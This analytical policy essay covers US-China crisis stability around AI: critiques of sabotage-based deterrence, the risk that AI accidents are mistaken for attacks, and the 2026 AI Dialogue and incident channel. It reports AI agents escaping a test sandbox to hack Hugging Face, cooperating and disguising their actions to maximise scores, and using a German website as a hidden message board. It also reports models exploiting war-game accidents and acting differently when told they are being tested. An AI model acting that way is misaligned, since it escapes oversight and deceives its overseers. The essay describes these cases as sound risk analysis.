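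Rivals may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) identifies a key assumption of MAIM, that rivals can detect some level of progress and stop it before it leads to AI smarter than people. Hendrycks and Khoja report his argument that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might take only days or weeks, but they reply that most projections are of months to years. If Abecassis is right, governments would have to set the threshold for action earlier, where the danger is harder to prove and more ordinary work would become a target.

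The last premise is that the victim would respond with restraint. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Given that risk, Chinese leaders might decide that living with American superiority was safer than attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who attacked. That is true of the saboteur's threat, but it doesn't establish how the victim would respond.

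Suppose, in the earlier example, that sabotage has an even chance of keeping the weaker country's later odds at 50 percent instead of 20. Sabotage would then be worth 15 percentage points on average, so the victim could deter it only by threatening a larger loss. Mueller doubts that damaging the attacker's own AI industry would be enough, because a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its projects to stop the leader's. If so, the victim would have to threaten something more valuable, such as the attacker's power grid or armed forces, and the conflict would no longer be only about AI.

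Protecting AI projects against small attacks could increase the danger of large ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if developers made their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Governments would then have to choose between accepting a rival's lead and bombing a nuclear power.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep racing and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the country down, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. These benefits are real but much smaller than the stalemate implied by the comparison with nuclear deterrence. MAIM is more convincing as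 an explanation of why governments would be tempted to attack than as a way to prevent attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best defence is that the race itself creates much of this danger. Governments would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and agreed limits would be safer than improvising. Critics can accept this and still worry that a public doctrine would make sabotage seem legitimate.

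### If leads are short or power shifts slowly

The United States has faced a similar decision about China before. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson described in *International Security* in 2000. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the military balance, and although officials did not want China to have one, they did not expect it to harm the United States enough to justify a war.

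A lead in AI may also be too short to justify a first strike. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and a rival can reduce the gap further by stealing a finished model. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China wanted to exploit.

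Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would make short leads much more dangerous. If AI research ran ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. But that lead would change the balance of power only if the leading country turned its research into weapons and wealth before its rival caught up.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that this would happen quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast, and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Many military tasks are open-ended, and even an excellent design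 for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained crews and commanders who trust it.

Their argument is weakest for hacking and code-breaking, where a computer can check whether an attack works and nobody has to build a factory. So a sudden shift in cyber power seems more plausible than one in military power as a whole. Hacking and code-breaking are also the abilities that have frightened governments most in 2026.

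A gradual shift can also lead to war. In the two-year example, peace holds if the country's chance of winning falls only from 70 percent to 50. But if the winner would keep the prize for ten years, and both countries value every year equally, a permanent fall from 70 percent to 65 makes attacking worthwhile, because fighting now is worth 6.9 and waiting is worth at most 6.75. Patience helps to keep a trade truce, but here it makes war more attractive. Leaders are less worried by a gradual decline only if they expect their chances to recover, or if war would be very damaging.

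Some RAND researchers would therefore focus on making a lead less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, proposes restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats to attack. In the two-year example, the weaker country would no longer have a reason to strike first if better defences raised its later chance of winning from 20 percent to above 40.

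Such defences conflict with MAIM when they protect AI projects, because MAIM requires those projects to stay vulnerable. Mueller acknowledges that a country can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also reassure its rival by leaving them exposed. Protecting power grids, hospitals and military communications conflicts less with MAIM. It would make each country less afraid of its rival's AI without making it harder for either to stop a project that seemed about to go out of control.

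## Accidents mistaken for attacks

A crisis could begin with a leader ordering a strike on a rival's AI project. It could also begin by accident, without either government wanting it, if one country's AI system failed and the other country mistook the failure for an attack. Threats of retaliation would do little to prevent this kind of accidental escalation.

### From failure to response

A warning system could report an attack that isn't happening. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. An AI system that combined satellite images, radio intercepts and ship movements might make fewer such mistakes. But officers would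 find a false warning harder to dismiss if they couldn't see which data had produced it.

A weapon or vehicle could also act unexpectedly. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as a hostile missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Britain was an ally, so no crisis followed. Uncrewed craft put fewer lives at risk, which may be why the crew of a Chinese navy ship felt free to seize an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016. China returned it five days later. An armed drone that strayed off course near Taiwan would be more alarming, and it would have no crew to explain what had happened.

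The newest possibility is that an AI agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks by itself, breaks into foreign systems without being told to.

The affected country first has to notice that something has failed, and its engineers may see only symptoms, such as a substation switching itself off. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, writes that officials would need to find out whether the anomaly is real or faked, and whether it is confined to one place or spreading. Speed adds to the harm because an AI agent can reach several more networks while people are still checking the first alarm.

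Investigators then have to work out whose system was responsible and whether anyone intended what it did. They often identify hackers by their habits, but Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown's CSET, quoted in Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (2026), expects this method to fail if everybody uses agents with the same tactics. Intent is even harder to establish, because tracing an intrusion to one company's servers doesn't show whether a person ordered it, and the company itself may not know what its agents were doing.

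Leaders have to decide what to do before these questions have good answers. They may also get advice from AI systems, and Qi worries that they could rely heavily on recommendations based on flawed data or an algorithm they can't examine. Both countries' presidents have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but their promise still allows AI to shape the warnings and options that those humans see.

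Retaliation would probably look unprovoked to the country whose system had failed, especially if its leaders hadn't yet heard about the failure. The first deliberate hostile act would then come from a government that thought it was defending itself. Automatic defences could make this worse by hitting back at a foreign server before any official had looked at the evidence.

### How distrust changes the same evidence

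Bayes' rule can put numbers on Xiao's warning that distrust makes accidents look like attacks. Suppose a power cut hits several Chinese cities, and investigators trace it to software on American servers. They judge that this evidence is three times as likely after an attack as after an accident. To apply the rule, they take the odds they would have given an attack before seeing the evidence and multiply them by three:

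*odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × 3*

A fairly trusting government might think that only 5 percent of such incidents are attacks. Its odds triple from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of about 14 percent. A distrustful government that starts at 40 percent sees its odds triple from 40:60 to 120:60, or 67 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the first concludes that the incident was probably an accident and the second that it was probably an attack.

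Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American AI system has malfunctioned, and Beijing considers such a message four times as likely after an accident as after an attack. The message divides the odds of an attack by four, so the distrustful government's estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 67 percent to 33 percent.

The message works only if Beijing believes it. The factor of four could reflect a belief that Washington would send the message after 80 percent of accidents and 20 percent of attacks. If Beijing instead thinks Washington would send it after 70 percent of attacks, the message lowers Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack only from 67 percent to 64 percent. Distrust therefore makes an attack seem more likely and also weakens the explanation.

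Silence from Washington is also evidence. Under the original assumptions, Washington would say nothing after 20 percent of accidents and 80 percent of attacks, so silence quadruples the odds that the incident was an attack.

| Estimated probability of an attack | Trusting government | Distrustful government |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 5% | 40% |
| After the evidence | 14% | 67% |
| If a credible message then arrives | 4% | 33% |
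| If no message arrives | 39% | 89% |

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 has a drawback. Once a government expects a call after an accident, silence looks worse than before, even if the other side is quiet only because it hasn't found the fault.

Whether a government retaliates also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If retaliating against an accident does 3 units of harm and failing to answer a real attack does 2, retaliation is the better choice when the probability of an attack is above 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 60 percent. The distrustful government would retaliate when it puts that probability at 67 percent, but would hold back after the message because its estimate is no longer above 60 percent.

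If leaders believe that a fast-moving attack will soon disable their own forces, the harm from failing to answer it might be 12 instead of 2, and the threshold for retaliation drops to 20 percent. The distrustful government would then retaliate even after receiving a message it found credible and judging the event twice as likely to be an accident as an attack. Fear of running out of time can therefore do as much damage as distrust, and more time to investigate would help even if trust stayed low.

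### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models, running as agents, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended byproduct of attempts to solve the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of agents had cooperated and disguised what they were doing. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how to get the highest score.

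The main phase of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Fortune (2026). On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from beginning to end. The company didn't know which model was behind it and had reported it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies' first accounts differed on how the agents had got in.

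The slow identification of the accident is the most worrying part for international crises. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had records of its own agents' work and has since acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A government can't promptly and honestly explain an accident if the company that caused it hasn't noticed it or hasn't told anyone.

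Hugging Face took the news calmly. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malice. The companies were free to talk to each other and agreed to investigate together.

If the agents had broken into the computers of a Chinese power company instead, Chinese investigators would have found an organised, partly disguised intrusion and, with luck, traced it to an American company that has worked for the Pentagon since 2025. Hugging Face published its disclosure on the day that the release of Kimi K3 set off the worst of the distillation dispute, so an attack on Chinese systems could have looked like part of it.

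Some evidence would have suggested an accident. A spy agency has little reason to look for the answers to an AI test, and a careful saboteur would probably not make so many moves at once. But AI agents don't always leave signs of their purpose. If they had used the power company's computers only to reach something else, the company's engineers would have seen the intrusion but no sign of the test.

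The best evidence of innocence would be the agents' recorded reasoning, which METR was able to examine because OpenAI cooperated. Giving that record to Beijing would be much harder, because it would expose the workings of an unreleased American model, and American agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting this same kind of material by deception. Washington might offer a summary instead, but Chinese officials could not check what it left out.

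They would also have reason to doubt OpenAI's openness. In September, Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) described a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website that spring and that the company had declined to disclose it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the site as a message board and that OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks. The case caused no diplomatic crisis, because Germany is an American ally and a website is less critical than a power grid. But it shows that agents can end up in foreign systems and that the company responsible may have its own reasons for saying nothing.

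The publicity since July may have made it easier to believe a claim that "our AI did it by itself", which would have sounded like a poor excuse a few years ago. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A Chinese investigator now knows that such accidents happen, and should therefore think a deliberate attack less likely. But a government planning real sabotage could exploit this by falsely blaming a runaway agent.

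### Intrusions that were no accident

A government that has found several deliberate intrusions will think it more likely that the next one is deliberate too. The best-known Chinese case is Volt Typhoon, American researchers' name for a state-sponsored hacking group that has been entering critical infrastructure on Guam and the US mainland since mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) explains the assessment that the group is preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion in 2023, but with only medium confidence.

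American efforts to remove Volt Typhoon have not stopped it. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks, which sources say also affected Energy Department facilities. The hackers worked through ordinary devices they had taken over, and they replaced these devices frequently. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) says they used this system to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks.

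In August, American officials seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. The Justice Department said a Chinese company ran the platforms and that its clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). If a private company does such work for the state, tracing an intrusion to a company doesn't rule out government involvement. Chinese officials could reason the same way about an intrusion traced to an American AI developer.

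Beijing rejects the charges and makes its own. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that the day after the seizures, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement lacked evidence. Lin accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing the means to disrupt it. The centre keeps the country's official time, on which telephone networks, banks and power grids depend. China's Ministry of State Security first made this accusation in October 2025, and Lin complained that Washington had never responded. The Chinese security company 360 also says clues from attacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin led to an NSA hacking unit.

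Feng also quotes an unnamed expert who says that NightEagle, a group allegedly based in the United States, has spied on Chinese technology and AI companies. If an American AI agent got into one of those companies' systems by accident, the defenders would already be expecting American spies.

The public evidence for the American charges is stronger, because private researchers have described Volt Typhoon's methods in detail for years. That difference may not matter much in a crisis, because Chinese officials would act on what they believed about the NSA, and they can hardly expect the agency to confirm or deny its operations.

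These intrusions also make it hard to judge how serious an accident is. As with the theft of a model's weights, the victim can't be sure whether an intruder came to spy or to sabotage, even if it was an AI agent only looking for computing power. Because each government believes the other is preparing to disrupt its infrastructure, an accidental failure during a dispute over Taiwan could look like the start of that disruption.

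This record is also somewhat reassuring, because neither country has answered the other's hacking with force. Chinese hackers have spent more than five years inside American infrastructure, and Beijing accuses Washington of similar conduct, yet both have relied on public accusations, seizures and sanctions. An AI agent that only broke in and copied data would probably draw the same response. Restraint is less certain if the agent destroys something, since neither government has yet had to respond to a large blackout it blamed on the other.

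### AI advice in simulated crises

In 2024, researchers published the first studies of what language models do when asked to lead or advise a country in a crisis. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, who put models in charge of eight simulated countries. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, even when peaceful options were available. In another 2024 study, models playing a war game between the United States and China could be more aggressive than human security experts.

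The most relevant newer experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), includes accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing each nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and it told only the side that chose the action that the change was an accident.

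In war games played by AI models, at least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that an accident escalated. Tactical nuclear weapons were involved in 95 percent of the games, and opponents backed off after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The models sometimes reduced their violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

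Some models also tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that an unintended escalation had opened "a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now expect it to take wild risks. A human leader could also be tempted to let an opponent mistake a malfunction for resolve, which is another reason the leader might not admit that it was an accident.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

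The game's rules probably account for some of the violence. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. A player trying to win has little reason to make concessions and, unlike a real leader, doesn't have to live in the country being put at risk.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real countries and a much larger sample. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight American and Chinese models each answered 9,514 versions of the scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Z.AI's GLM. These figures are far below Payne's, but the two studies measure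 different things. The benchmark's models also answered single questions with five options, so they had no opponent to compete against.

The models' inconsistency may matter more to a government than their average aggression. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. One official might be told to threaten force, while a colleague who asks the same question a minute later is told to do nothing. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so their recommendations depended partly on the country they were advising.

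The language of a prompt can affect whether an AI model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch 93 percent of the time in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. The experiment presented the decision as a board game in which launching always won, and it did not test Chinese.

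Models also behave differently when told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The models gave 12,800 ratings across 32 combinations of factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered every model's score and reduced the average from about 21 to 7. A defence ministry that told a model it was being tested could approve it for its good behaviour and then receive quite different advice in use.

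None of these experiments can show how likely AI is to cause a war. The models answer alone, whereas a president has advisers who argue, a military that reports practical difficulties and an opponent who may call. The researchers also had to invent situations that no nuclear power has faced, so there are no real decisions to compare the results with. Several of the models were out of date by the time the studies appeared. But the experiments do give good reason to distrust a single confident answer from a model, particularly under a deadline.

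### How AI could improve warning and judgement

AI might also help prevent such mistakes. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, it would produce about 100 false alarms and one real warning, so an officer who sees an alarm should assume only about a 1 percent chance that it is real. If AI cut the false alarms to ten, that chance would rise to about 9 percent. The officer would face far fewer alarms, and each would deserve more attention.

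AI can also speed up the search for an innocent explanation. At Hugging Face, AI analysis of security data first revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. Safeguards on leading commercial models had blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.AI. Hugging Face ran its own copy and needed no help from Z.AI or Beijing. The case is therefore better evidence for having a capable model ready than for international cooperation when AI fails, although Xiao uses it to support the latter.

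The same kind of analysis could help a government tell an accident from an attack before its leaders had to decide how to respond. It would help most if the system listed several explanations with the evidence for each, instead of giving a single verdict.

People would still have to know when to doubt a machine's answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the American public. The military group was less prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting such answers too readily, which suggests that training can reduce it. But the paper warns that some risks come from senior commanders' decisions about how to use AI, and better training for operators would not fix those.

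A more accurate warning system could make this habit harder to resist. Petrov doubted his satellites' warning partly because the system was new. An officer whose AI had been right for ten years would find it much harder to report its warning as a malfunction.

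## Dialogues and emergency channels

When a warning looks doubtful, officials can search for more data or ask the other government what happened. Asking helps only if the other government gives a credible answer. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on two ways to communicate about AI: the AI Dialogue, a series of scheduled talks between officials, and the incident channel, a direct line for urgent warnings.

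### What talking can achieve

A channel lets each government tell the other things it could not observe, such as whether an attack is planned. On October 30, 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. Milley told Li that none was coming, and called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Li probably found the reassurance more credible because the two men had known each other for years, which is a good argument for regular talks even when they produce no agreements.

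A channel also gives leaders a reason to wait. A president whose advisers want to retaliate can tell them that the United States has sent Beijing a question and that the answer may take an hour.

But a government can lie over an emergency channel. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline to Moscow against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, though they had just killed its president. A channel helps against what RAND calls accidental and inadvertent escalation. It does very little to stop a government that has decided to attack, and may even help that government by letting it send false reassurances.

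### From Geneva to the White House

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. American officials called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials also called them constructive, but complained about U.S. chip controls. The meeting produced no joint statement or shared project.

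The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which consisted largely of technical experts. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, supported by agencies that regulate AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Geopolitechs offers a kinder interpretation, in which Beijing used the talks to steady the whole relationship, as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, the two sides also had different ideas about when to stop, because talks about risk become more useful when the relationship breaks down, while talks meant to steady it have less purpose.

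No second round of talks followed for more than two years. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a person who urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks and said it was not "particularly interested". The two governments negotiated mainly about chips instead. The same article attributes the change of mind in spring 2026 to Anthropic's Mythos model, which alarmed both governments. Officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel before Trump flew to Beijing in May.

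At that summit the presidents agreed to start government talks on AI. China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement on May 19, before the White House formally did so. Trump told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails", but also said it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite and promised a protocol to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

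Arranging the talks took another four months. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted solely to AI. On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan, in offices lent by JPMorgan. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent proposed that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Greer said that chip controls, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen, were excluded. Li called the talks "not bad", and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

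The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes these exchanges as part of consultations on trade and the economy, so the talks may have been less exclusively about AI than Chen's sources expected. Even so, Trump and Xi had approved both the Dialogue and the channel by the end of that week.

### Two accounts of the same agreement

The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, September 25. Beijing published its own the next day, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full list. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both accounts together, making their differences easy to see.

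| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | Already established | Agreed, to be established |
| Purpose | Views on risks and benefits | Views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, to be established | Agreed, to be established |

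The texts are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording together. Both contain only a promise to create the incident channel, so neither is evidence that it already exists.

The two governments also use different names for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Beijing is polite about the change but still uses "AI" in its own text. The difference would hardly matter in a communiqué, but it might in an emergency procedure. As researchers usually define superintelligence, a channel for superintelligence incidents would cover none of the accidents of 2026. Washington evidently doesn't intend that, but duty officers need a written definition, and the two governments haven't agreed on which term to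 use.

Washington and Beijing also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. A narrow warning line is compatible with both positions, which may be why it was among the first things they agreed on.

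The Chinese list ends with a separate promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also treats this as a result of the summit. Having both a military line and an AI line could cause some confusion. If an AI-controlled drone strayed towards a warship, officials would have to decide whether to use one or both, and the other side might hear two versions of events.

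### The exchange due in November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the American plan on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the Dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the Dialogue.

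The Chinese account of that meeting gives little sign that it did. Xinhua reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions neither the Dialogue nor the incident channel. Xi may have preferred general language, but the meeting was an obvious occasion to announce a date, a host or a head of delegation.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date on November 17. A week later, a caption in an article by Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the exchange as due that month. There was no public confirmation by early December. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, which could count as an "exchange". But an unannounced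 conversation would do little for public confidence, and a missed date would be a poor start for talks that are supposed to continue when relations are bad.

Bessent clearly leads the American side. He Lifeng was his counterpart in September, although the Chinese text doesn't name anyone to head the Dialogue. Having the treasury secretary in charge helps because he can reach Trump quickly and Beijing takes him seriously. But Bessent also negotiates the trade truce, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an AI warning from his office was also meant to gain leverage in talks over soybeans and magnets. The Treasury is also not an obvious place to find people who can tell a runaway AI agent from a spy.

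Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' backing isn't enough without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. Leaders by themselves, it says, create "a channel rather than a process". That describes the position in December 2026 well, though it may be too generous, since the channel itself may not be working yet.

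### What counts as an incident

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Bessent has since spoken of serious incidents involving a government's own "SI models", but three cases from 2026 show how much this leaves unclear.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and used a German website as a message board. In June, EconoTimes reports, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. None of these three incidents affected China, so Washington would have had to warn Beijing about them only if the test for reporting were loss of control over a capable model rather than damage to the other country. Each warning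 would have embarrassed a leading American company.

A narrow definition of a reportable AI incident would keep the emergency line quiet, so a message on it would get attention, but officials would have no practice using it when a real emergency came. A broad definition would give them practice, though it might bury an important warning among trivial ones. It would also give each government a running list of the other's security failures, which is a serious objection in both capitals. One compromise would be to report any case in which an AI system entered a computer in the other country without permission, whatever it did there. An engineer could apply this test without guessing at the political consequences.

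Open-weight models cause a further difficulty. If criminals in a third country run a copy of a Chinese model and it attacks an American hospital, the developer in Beijing may know nothing about it. It isn't clear whether this would count as an incident involving China's models, though Washington might think so.

The governments have also not said who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still need to agree on what should trigger an alert and how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. This seems sensible, but it postpones the hard cases, because the information needed to prove that an incident was an accident is often sensitive.

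### The line to Moscow

The usual model for such a channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which grew out of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev, and he broadcast a later one on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments signed a hotline agreement in June 1963 and opened the line that August. They communicated by teleprinter rather than by voice, because written messages were easier to translate accurately and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour.

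The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and US aircraft took off from a carrier to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going, so that Soviet forces nearby would not think the aircraft were about to join the war. In an AI incident, one country could similarly respond to something unexpected while its rival sees the response without knowing the reason for it, and a short explanation could reach the rival before anyone acts.

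The Soviet-American arrangements had two features that the American-Chinese one lacks. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed on what each had to report, including any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to nuclear war. They also kept their hotline separate from their other disputes. In July 1984, months after Soviet negotiators had walked out of nuclear arms talks, the two sides agreed to add fax capability to the hotline.

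This does not prove that the hotline prevented a war. Leaders who want to avoid war will usually find a way to communicate, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did before the hotline existed. The hotline made communication quicker, and neither side saw answering as a favour to the other.

### When Beijing did not pick up

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008, but communication in crises has been poor. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, couldn't get a senior official on the telephone and waited about twelve hours for a meeting. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington sent a carefully worded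 letter of regret.

On February 4, 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon requested a call between the two defence ministers. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, had complained in 2021 that American calls had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

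The unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023 probably had different causes, though Americans often discuss them together. In 2001 Chinese officials seem to have had no agreed position, and nobody wanted to speak before the leadership had one. Better procedures might fix that problem. In 2023 Beijing knew what had happened and chose not to talk, and more staff would not have changed that decision. Milley's calls show that Chinese officials sometimes answer even when relations are bad.

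Beijing has suspended scheduled talks more openly. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks, including those between theatre commanders and those on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation in five other areas, including narcotics and climate change. Xi and Biden did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation that had begun the previous November, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

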